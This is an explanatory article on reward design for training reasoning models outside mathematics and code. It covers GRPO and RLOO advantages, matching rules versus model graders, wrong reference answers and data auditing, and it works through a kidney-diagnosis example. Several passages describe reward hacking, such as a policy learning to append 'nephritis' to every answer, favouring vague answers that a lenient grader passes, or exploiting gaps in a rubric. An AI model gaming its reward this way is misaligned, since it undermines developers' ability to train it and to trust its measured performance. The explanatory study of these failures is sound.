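# Reward designs for reinforcement learning outside mathematics and code: pass-fail, soft, verifier-free and hybrid

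## How rewards train a reasoning model, and what is missing without an exact checker

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It is the main method for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

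The reward and the choice of questions are the only ways a developer can convey to the model what a good answer is. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by checking whether the final number matches the stored one or whether the code passes its tests. Questions in medicine, law or economics often have right answers too, but no short program can recognise them in every wording a model might choose. Reward designs for such tasks replace the program with something else, and most of their strengths and failures follow from the choice of replacement.

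### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. For each question, the training software samples a group of responses from the policy, commonly four, eight or sixteen. Each response consists of a reasoning trace and a final answer, and the responses differ because the sampling is random. A reward function scores each response, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group to calculate the response's advantage.

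The most common formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response, a negative one lowers it, and the size sets how hard the push is. In symbols, the update follows the average of $A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ the response, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that response. GRPO applies the same $A_i$ to every token, or word fragment, of the response. A good final answer therefore also reinforces the reasoning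 in front of it, including any steps that were wrong, and a bad one drags down the whole trace. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.

GRPO's main attraction is that it needs fewer computing resources than the older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually trains a second network, about as large as the policy, only to estimate the expected reward (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

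REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) also does without the second network. In the version that *Back to Basics* (2024) sets out, each response's baseline is the average reward of the other responses, and there is no division by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that leaving a response out of its own baseline gives the same result as subtracting the plain group mean, up to a constant factor. GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in dividing by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. In a group of two, GRPO turns rewards of 1 and 0 into advantages of +1 and -1, and it gives the same advantages for rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. RLOO would give the second pair advantages of +0.01 and -0.01.

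With either formula, only the differences between rewards within a group matter. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing, and a group whose rewards are all equal provides no training signal.

### Where exact checking came from, and why it worked

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shaped the early chat assistants, the reward comes from another neural network. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and the policy may exploit its flaws instead of improving. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without any improvement on the intended task.

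In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model in the RLHF objective with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward when a program confirms the answer and nothing otherwise. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They acknowledge that others had already used answer matching to train models in mathematics. Their contribution was to make it one stage of a general training recipe, with roughly 30,000 prompts that covered school and competition mathematics and instructions whose constraints a program can test. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. The check alone worked better than the check combined with a reward model's score.

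Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described training a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each. A response earned an accuracy reward if its final answer matched the reference answer or its code passed the tests, and a format reward if it put its reasoning between the right tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

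Exact checking suited this kind of training partly because it is fast. R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400 steps and produced more than five million responses, too many to grade by hand, but comparing two numbers takes almost no compute. Persuasive wording also can't make a wrong answer pass an equality test, so the reward stays closely tied to correct answers however long training continues. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, however, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a text comparison may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, mistakes included.

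For general requests, which lack such a check, DeepSeek went back to learned reward models. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. It named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build, and called large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

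### One diagnosis, four answers

Writing is an extreme case, since a good essay has no reference text to match. Medicine is more instructive because it often has a right answer. In one example, a patient starts a new antibiotic and develops fever, a rash and rising creatinine, a blood marker that climbs when the kidneys filter poorly. The data set stores each question with a reference answer, which counts as correct. Here it is "acute interstitial nephritis", an inflammation of the tissue around the kidney's tubules, caused by a reaction to the drug. The policy produces four responses. A matching rule, the simplest kind of checker, compares each final answer with the reference word for word.

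| Response | Final answer | Medical status | Exact-match reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | acute interstitial nephritis | correct | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | drug-induced tubulointerstitial nephritis | correct, but reworded | 0 | -0.58 |
| C | acute kidney injury | true but incomplete | 0 | -0.58 |
| D | acute glomerulonephritis | wrong | 0 | -0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each of the others gets -0.25 / 0.433 ≈ -0.58. (Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which gives 1.5 and -0.5. RLOO gives 1 and -0.33.) In every version, B gets the same advantage as D, even though B names the right disease and adds its cause, while D names an inflammation of a different part of the kidney, the filtering units. Because the advantage applies to the whole response, training makes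 B's sound reasoning about the drug, the fever and the rash less likely along with its wording.

B is a false negative, a correct answer that earns no reward. Had the rule accepted it, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, -1, -1. Rejecting B therefore also raises the advantage for A's exact phrase by almost three quarters and softens the penalty on the wrong diagnosis.

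A looser rule can produce the opposite error, a false positive, in which a wrong answer earns reward. Suppose the rule accepts any answer that contains "nephritis". B now passes, but so does the wrong answer D, because "glomerulonephritis" contains the string. The rewards 1, 1, 0, 1 give A, B and D an advantage of +0.58 each and C one of -1.73, so the algorithm discourages only C, which was true but incomplete. Over many kidney questions, a policy could learn to end every answer with "nephritis" whatever the patient has, which would be a simple form of reward hacking.

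Whether C's zero is an error depends on what the question is meant to test. Gupta and Joshi define both kinds of error relative to the reward the designer intends, and note that this intention is already a choice. An examiner who wants the diagnosis fails C. Another might give it part of the marks because it at least identifies a kidney problem. Giving part of the marks requires a soft reward, on a continuous or many-step scale, because a binary reward can only be 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

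### What a reward can consult

Outside mathematics and code, a task may lack a reference answer, a checker, or both. Often only the checker is missing. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw on a collection of 638,000 college-level exam questions, with medicine, law and economics among the largest subjects. Experts wrote an answer to every question, but there is no program that can recognise a correct answer in free wording. For other tasks, such as advising a worried patient, there may be no single answer to store. It therefore makes sense to sort reward designs by the information they use.

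Some rewards use both a reference answer and a checker. The checker can be a matching rule or a model grader, which is a language model that decides whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer. Su and colleagues use a model grader, and the reward is either its verdict (0 or 1) or the probability it gives to the verdict "1". A competent grader would pass B. But the grader is a neural network that the policy can learn to exploit, a problem DeepSeek wanted to avoid, and it takes up memory throughout training.

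Other designs keep the reference answer but drop the checker. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the policy write only its reasoning, then append the reference answer. They use a reference-probability reward, which is the probability the policy assigns to that answer after its reasoning. Reasoning that points to a drug reaction in the interstitial tissue ought to make "acute interstitial nephritis" fairly likely, even if the policy would have phrased the diagnosis as B does.

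A rubric reward replaces the single right answer with a list of criteria, which a language model judge applies to the response. For the kidney patient, the criteria might be that the response identifies the antibiotic as the cause, places the inflammation in the interstitial tissue, and advises stopping the drug. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger judge does not prevent hacking when the rubric leaves out important failures.

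*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes label-free rewards as signals that the policy generates by itself, without correct answers to compare against. They usually measure the policy's confidence or the agreement among its responses. Agreement is hard to measure in the kidney group because the four responses contain four different strings, so a majority vote has no winner unless something first recognises A and B as the same answer.

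A hybrid reward combines two or more of these signals. Yang and colleagues also sort rewards by the evidence behind them. They include one more source, the observable result of an action, such as a game won or a program that runs, but a diagnosis on paper has no such result.

The evidence on all of these designs covers a narrower range of tasks than they are meant for. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from the Qwen family, few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Results on competition problems may not carry over to tasks such as diagnosis.

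The vocabulary is also confusing, especially the term "verifier-free". Zhou and colleagues use it for a reward that needs no checker but does need a reference answer for every question. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, use it for a reward that needs neither. Their reward favours responses that would change the policy's parameters only slightly if it trained on them, which they take as a sign that the response already fits the policy. *DARL* (2026) describes verifier-free rewards as working "without external supervision", although its own reward is the policy's confidence in a supplied reference answer. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) groups both kinds under label-free learning. *RLPR* (2025) has "without Verifiers" in its subtitle, but it does distinguish its own reward, which depends on the reference answer, from self-reward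 methods that concentrate the policy on answers it already favours.

Label-free and reference-probability rewards have different effects when the policy is confidently wrong. Suppose most of its responses to the kidney question settle on glomerulonephritis. A label-free reward for agreement reinforces that error. A reference-probability reward should give the same reasoning a low score, because reasoning that leads to glomerulonephritis makes the reference answer, "acute interstitial nephritis", unlikely to come next. This protection requires a separate answer for every task, which Yang and colleagues consider close to ordinary human supervision. A hospital with ten thousand case descriptions and no agreed diagnoses could start training with a label-free reward at once, but it could use a reference-probability reward only after someone had supplied ten thousand answers.

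## Preparing questions and reference answers

The choice of reward depends first on whether the questions have reference answers. For *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 2.8 million questions from web documents. For 18% of the questions, the document contained no answer, so they can be used only with label-free or rubric rewards unless someone supplies the answers.

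The reliability of existing reference answers depends partly on who wrote them. Exam writers wrote the answers in ExamQA (which Su and colleagues use), web users wrote those in WebInstruct, and a language model wrote those in NaturalReasoning. Su and colleagues print a NaturalReasoning question that asks for the second derivative of $2x^3e^{4x}$. The stored answer simplifies to $(6x^2+32x^3+32x^4)e^{4x}$, but the correct one is $(12x+48x^2+32x^3)e^{4x}$, so a policy that differentiates correctly gets no reward. Experts are a safer source, although *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* warns that reliable answers become scarcer as models approach expert level.

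Next is the length of the reference answer, because a long answer can be worded in more ways than any rule can list. About 31% of NaturalReasoning's questions have a reference answer of fewer than ten words, and 51% have a longer one, often a summary of the source document. Last is the number of different answers that would be right. "What is the diagnosis?" may have one answer that can be worded several ways, while "Which drug could have caused this?" has dozens of right answers, and a grader that compares them with a single stored drug would mark nearly all of them wrong.

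### Multiple choice or a short free answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problems of answer length and wording, because the response ends in a letter that a program compares with the reference letter. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) assembled 588,645 questions for *Nemotron-CrossThink*, about half of them multiple choice. Language models wrote 192,930 of the questions, some from lists of topics and some from textbooks. For the topic-based questions, DeepSeek-R1 produced several solutions each, and its majority answer became the reference. Filters discarded multiple-choice questions whose stored answer was not among the options and open questions whose answer was longer than ten words.

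The drawback of multiple choice is that a policy guessing at random among four options earns full reward a quarter of the time. In a group of eight such guesses, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.75^8 \approx 0.90$, so about nine groups in ten produce a training signal even though every answer is a guess. If two of the eight guesses are correct, the average number, each correct one gets a GRPO advantage of +1.73, the same as the one accepted diagnosis in the kidney example.

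Over many questions luck favours no particular line of reasoning, so blind guessing mainly adds noise. Elimination is more worrying because a policy can get better at it without learning to solve anything. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put both into one formula for the chance that faulty reasoning still ends at the right option:

$$P(\text{right option} \mid \text{faulty reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

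Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of blind guessing, and $s$ is the probability that the policy picks the right option when it is not guessing blindly, for instance because the wrong options (the distractors) are implausible. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $s = 0.6$ and four options, the chance is 0.425. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers it only to 0.35. Keeping four options but writing better distractors, so that $s$ falls to 0.2, lowers it to 0.225.

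Their experiments partly support this. They cut the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, to two options for training and tested on ten. Qwen2-7B reached 39.9% when the remaining distractor was the weakest one, 46.7% when it was a random one and 47.0% when it was the strongest. Weak distractors therefore lowered accuracy, but choosing the strongest was barely better than choosing at random. Training on all ten options gave 50.1%, and Guo and colleagues find that a policy does best when training and test questions have the same number of options.

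The alternative is to delete the answer options. When Akter and colleagues did this throughout their data and discarded questions that made no sense without the options, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 55.66% to 56.87%. More than half of that gain came from the two mathematics benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about law or medicine.

Su and colleagues converted all of ExamQA this way. The dataset contains multiple-choice questions in 48 subjects, written in Chinese by experts. The researchers removed the distractors, kept the correct option as a reference of about four words, and used GPT-4o-mini to translate everything into English. To check the translations, they translated 5,000 items back into Chinese and used a model to score how close in meaning they were to the originals. The average score was 0.956, where 1 means identical. Questions in the applied sciences, which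 include medicine, scored lowest at 0.939. This score can stay high when a translation loses a "not" or changes a dose, so it doesn't replace reading some of the items.

Blind guesses are almost never right on the converted multiple-choice questions, but some of these questions no longer have a single right answer. One asks which physiological processes can occur in two kinds of wheat leaf cell under light. The reference answer is "Production of ATP and [H]", but a botanist could reasonably answer "respiration", which was presumably not among the original options.

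Guo and colleagues also object to deleting options because expert distractors record the mistakes people actually make, and because rewriting a question can change its meaning. Even so, free answers look like the better default for a task such as diagnosis if a competent grader is available (Su and colleagues' training results depend heavily on theirs). Without one, multiple choice is workable if the distractors are near misses. For the kidney patient, a useful distractor would be glomerulonephritis rather than a fractured wrist.

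### Filtering at scale

Hundreds of thousands of references are too many to check by hand, so the large data sets rely on models to filter them. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, built WebInstruct-verified from about 5 million web-crawled entries. They went back to the original pages and kept only questions that had a visible human-written answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected those with a short, checkable answer, which left about 1 million. After removing mathematics below university level, they had the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each question eight times and dropped those it got right every time or not at all, which left about 230,000.

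Dropping questions with no correct attempts removes references that no competent model would produce, along with some correct references to very hard questions. But a wrong reference that coincides with a common mistake will probably match one or two of the eight attempts, so the question stays. The check in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on science and mathematics questions, has the same weakness. One solution by the model GPT-OSS-120B confirmed about 80% of the answer keys, and a match in any of four further attempts confirmed another 8%.

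NaturalReasoning's filters work without human involvement and deal mostly with documents and questions. A model scored web pages for the reasoning they contained, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote a new question from each of the best pages and looked for an answer in the text. Software then removed near-duplicates and the 0.026% of items that overlapped with well-known benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues later took 12,349 science questions and kept the 7,646 on which Llama's response agreed with the reference. For the other 38%, either the reference or the response could have been wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on the smaller set, without reinforcement learning, raised accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond from 31.82% to 32.15%, which is less than one question.

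Developers also filter for difficulty, which can improve training but can also raise the share of bad references. Akter and colleagues dropped the non-mathematical questions that a 7-billion-parameter model could already answer, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the rest scored 67.99% on average instead of 65.84%. But bad references are more common among the questions that models fail. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 74% of the coding tasks that a model never solved had tests that would reject correct work, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) reports 37 wrong labels among 100 image questions that a model had failed. Training on such failures without checking them lowered the model's score from 87.4% to 80.8%.

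### What wrong references do

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong labels in a mathematics dataset were right. The dataset came from one of several studies that had concluded that RLVR tolerates wrong labels, even when all of them are wrong. Its labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and Kang were going to train. Of 20 labels they inspected, 8 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

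Training used GRPO with 16 responses per question. With 10% wrong labels, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data. The gap widened steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, reaching 9.8 points at 100%. In the main comparison, training on entirely wrong labels lowered scores by 9.0 points on the MATH-500 benchmark and 10.0 on AIME. This worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box.

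The problem could not be seen in the training reward, which averaged 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones because the policy already tended to produce those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the policy is rewarded for its habitual mistakes and stops exploring alternatives. Given several attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

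Suppose the stored answer to the kidney question is wrongly "acute glomerulonephritis", and two of the four responses make that mistake while two give the correct diagnosis. The mistaken responses get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones -1, every time the question comes up. If the stored answer were "fractured wrist", no response would match and the policy would learn nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of wrong label active and the second inactive. A grader that errs at random does not keep favouring the same wrong answer, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors mostly slow learning.

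Zhu and Kang's results with random labels complicate this account. When they used random integers between 1 and 1,000 as labels, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it began, worse than when it trained on its own mistakes. They don't explain the drop, but chance matches may be the cause. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match the random label, it gets an advantage of +3.87, so rare matches produce very large updates. Labels copied from the policy's own mistakes do more harm than random grading errors, but a data set full of random answers may do even more.

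Changing the algorithm did not help when half the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO on such labels, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean labels. One variant corrects the reward for a known error rate, and it failed even when they supplied the true rate. This correction assumes that errors are random, but real errors depend on the question, and the reward itself does not show which labels are wrong.

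Correcting the labels did help. They found errors in 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries. One author corrected each faulty example and another verified the correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected labels than on the original ones. This is their best evidence that the problem extends beyond small models and artificial errors.

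It was the only remedy that worked in their experiments, but they did not test relabelling during training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues replace a stored answer with the policy's majority answer once that answer has stayed the same over time and its share of the responses is rising. On 800 mathematics problems, half of them with inactive wrong labels, this raised average accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%. Across noise levels, the average gain with active labels was 3.9 points. Their proof assumes that the policy initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong label. If the wrong label is the policy's most common answer, that assumption fails and the majority vote would confirm the error. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a stricter version, which replaces a label only if the new answer passes a fixed reliability threshold and beats the old one by a set margin. Neither method uses outside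 knowledge, but *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a limited budget of true labels for selected questions and the policy's own answers for the rest.

### Auditing a sample before training

1. Draw at least 100 questions at random. Finding no errors in 100 still leaves room for a true error rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 300 the limit is about 1%.
2. Draw a second sample from the questions that the policy never gets right, and report its error rate separately.
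3. Ask a subject expert to answer each question before seeing the reference, and a second expert to settle disagreements. Software that flags suspicious labels is a poor substitute. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document labels, explains that such tools learn the errors themselves when these are frequent and systematic.
4. Write down every other answer that would be right, then extend the reference or narrow the question. In Zhu and Kang's source data, 9% of the labels marked wrong were valid answers that the reference had left out.
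5. Include questions on which the policy agrees with the reference, since they may share a mistake.
6. In law, technical standards and science, look for official corrections and retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found data sets that kept the uncorrected text, and an expert who consults the original document will find the same error there.

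## Pass-fail rewards from matching rules and model graders

Once a question has a sound reference answer, the training software has to check whether each response agrees with it. For a binary reward, either a matching rule or a model grader can do this, and the two tend to make opposite mistakes.

### From response to reward

The first step is to extract the final answer. The prompt tells the policy to mark it, usually with LaTeX's `\boxed` command, and the software copies the contents of the last box. If the policy omits the box, a correct answer normally earns no reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

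The software then normalises the answer by rewriting it in a standard form to remove trivial differences. In *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), normalising a mathematical answer means repairing small syntax errors, unifying the notation, simplifying the algebra and making the units consistent. Ordinary language has no standard form, so the paper's definition uses a similarity score and a threshold for verbal answers instead. In the kidney example, removing capitals and punctuation makes "Acute Interstitial Nephritis." match the reference, but such formatting changes cannot make "drug-induced tubulointerstitial nephritis" match it.

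Comparison comes last. Chen and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$E(q, r, a_{\text{ref}}) = \psi\big(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ extracts the final answer from response $r$ to question $q$, and $\psi$ normalises that answer, compares it with the reference $a_{\text{ref}}$ and returns 1 or 0.

Working checkers vary widely in how fully they implement this. The checker in verl, a popular training library, mostly compares strings. Two others, Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify, parse LaTeX and can recognise many equivalent expressions. A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

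Some developers also adjust the reward itself. In General-Reasoner, Ma and colleagues give a reward of -0.5 when no answer can be extracted from the response, and they subtract up to 0.5 from the reward for a correct answer if its length differs from the reference's. The length penalty discourages rambling, but it also lowers the reward for correct answers that are simply worded at greater length.

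### The case for pass or fail

A binary reward is easy to interpret, because its average is simply the share of responses that passed. If a share $p$ of a group passes, the GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When one answer in four passes, passes get +1.73 and failures get -0.58, as in the exact-match example. When three in four pass, passes get +0.58 and failures get -1.73. The update therefore gives the most weight to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones, with no scale to tune.

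A near miss also earns nothing. The answer "acute glomerulonephritis" shares a word with the reference and names the right organ, so a score based on similarity might give it partial credit, but a doctor who acted on it could choose the wrong treatment.

The strongest argument for strict rules is that they are hard for the policy to game, since persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision of three rule checkers on mathematics, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, and found it to be about 0.99 or higher. Strict rules still have bugs. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, presumably because it allowed a small relative error.

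### The answers that rules reject

This precision comes with low recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. For their mathematics test, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four training sets, sampled responses from several models and had GPT-4o label the responses. On a sample of 1,000 labels that included some science questions, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93). The figures below are for responses by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The general-science questions come from Ma and colleagues' WebInstruct-verified, which also covers subjects such as finance.

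| Rule checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics (mean of four sets) | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99-1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

At a recall of 0.47, a policy that answers 60% of the science questions correctly would receive an average reward of only about 0.28. In mathematics, recall was lower for stronger policies. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder questions that only stronger models solve, whose answers are more difficult for rules to match.

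Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across answer types in *VerifyBench*, a benchmark of 2,000 human-labelled responses. Half of the responses are correct, so guessing would score 50%. Math-Verify correctly judged 85.6% of numerical answers and 75.6% of algebraic expressions, but only 55.0% of multiple-choice answers and 51.6% of verbal ones. It was written for mathematics, so the last two figures mainly show that it transfers poorly to those answer types.

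Natural language can lead rule checkers to reject correct answers even in mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that another rule checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these confirmed 199. (The 38.5% is a share of all rejections, not of all correct answers.) Formatting and notation caused some of the mistaken rejections, but the most common cause was natural language in the answer or the reference, and almost every answer in medicine or law is in natural language.

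### Handing the comparison to a model

A model grader replaces $\psi$ and sometimes $\varepsilon$. It always receives the reference answer, so its task is much easier than solving the question. When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's grading accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

Designers differ on whether to show the grader the question too. Huang and colleagues gave their untrained graders only the reference and the extracted answer, because small models tended to overthink when they also had the question. They told the graders to return 1 if the two were mathematically equivalent, and 0 if they were not or if the answer was nonsense. But equivalence can depend on the question. "45°" matches "π/4" when the question asks for an angle, and "drug-induced" is an acceptable addition to the kidney diagnosis because the case description mentions a new antibiotic. Ma and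 colleagues therefore include the question, and so do Su and colleagues, who also give the grader the last line of the response.

Chen and colleagues' xVerify reads the whole response, so it needs no separate extraction step. The benefit seems to be small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *VerifyBench* is unrelated to Yan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, found that the 9-billion-parameter xVerify was 89.1% accurate with only the boxed answer and 91.0% with the full response. The responses averaged more than 4,500 tokens, so the grader must process far more text to gain about two points. Reading the full response also exposes the grader to more text that the policy controls.

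A developer can use an existing model as a grader by prompting it, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Su and colleagues ran a short round of reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the grader, saved its verdicts on 160,000 responses, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Because the responses were collected during training, the small grader was trained on the uneven, badly formatted output of a policy that is still learning. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 answer questions and compare its answers with the references, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter grader to reproduce both the written comparison and the verdict. For xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models to 24 data sets, labelled them with GPT-4o and human checks, and added variants with different wording and notation. xVerify outputs a verdict without written reasoning.

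For the kidney question, a competent grader accepts A and B and rejects C and D. The last two columns below are for a lenient grader that also accepts C because the patient does have acute kidney injury.

| Response | Exact match: reward | Advantage | Competent grader: reward | Advantage | Lenient grader: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: acute interstitial nephritis | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
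| B: drug-induced tubulointerstitial nephritis | 0 | -0.58 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C: acute kidney injury | 0 | -0.58 | 0 | -1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D: acute glomerulonephritis | 0 | -0.58 | 0 | -1 | 0 | -1.73 |

The competent grader scores B the same as A, which undoes the distortions of exact match. The lenient grader gives a vague answer as much reward as a diagnosis, and vague answers are easier to produce.

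Grading Chen and colleagues' test set of about 6,100 responses with GPT-4o cost $13.09, or $20.15 when the model wrote out its reasoning. At the lower price, grading the five million responses of the R1-Zero run would cost roughly $11,000. A local grader avoids the fee but still uses memory. Yan and colleagues consider the computation comparable to that of generating the policy's responses if the local grader writes out its reasoning.

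### Which way graders err

Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

A likely reason is that a rule rejects any answer in a form its programmer didn't foresee. A model grader judges meaning, and a capable policy's wrong answers usually look right, with suitable units and technical terms. Li and colleagues blame the looser standards of general-purpose models. Their benchmark has nearly 4,000 university-level and competition questions in four sciences, each with one response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and labels from human experts. The table shows accuracy and then recall, in percent, for graders that read the whole response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens.

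| Grader | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 8B | 81.6 / 55.8 | 96.3 / 96.5 | 89.2 / 91.1 | 92.6 / 92.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, general-purpose | 85.4 / 80.1 | 92.6 / 95.9 | 84.3 / 92.9 | 97.0 / 98.5 |
| General-Reasoner's grader, 1.5B | 68.8 / 88.1 | 75.1 / 88.6 | 73.1 / 85.7 | 94.3 / 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, general-purpose | 77.9 / 47.5 | 89.5 / 93.6 | 54.6 / 29.5 | 86.7 / 86.6 |

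Because 45% of the responses are correct, the overall scores imply that xVerify accepted about 6% of the wrong answers, Qwen3-14B about 11%, and General-Reasoner's grader about 33%. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised graders are strict and general ones lenient, but General-Reasoner's grader is specialised and the most lenient of these three. Its score may be partly unfair, since every model had to use xVerify's prompt.

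Some graders are more likely to reject correct answers than to accept wrong ones. xVerify failed to recognise almost half of the correct mathematics answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Whether a grader leans towards accepting or rejecting can also change with its settings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 83.0% of the correct biology answers when it could write only eight tokens, but 29.5% when it could write thousands. A developer therefore has to test a grader with the exact prompt and output limit that the training run will use.

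Just over half of Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench is mathematical reasoning, and the rest is general and logical reasoning. Its results are broken down by answer type. Large general-purpose models do well on it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 95.9% overall and 91.4% on verbal answers, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 61.0% overall. Common errors include rejecting a list because its items are in a different order, or an expression because it is not simplified.

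VerifyBench is also useful for checking graders that were tested on their developers' own data. On Chen and colleagues' test set, the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. On VerifyBench, the same xVerify model scored 82.5% and Math-Verify 67.0%. *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduces another family of specialised graders, meant for both evaluation and training, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 92.6% on VerifyBench.

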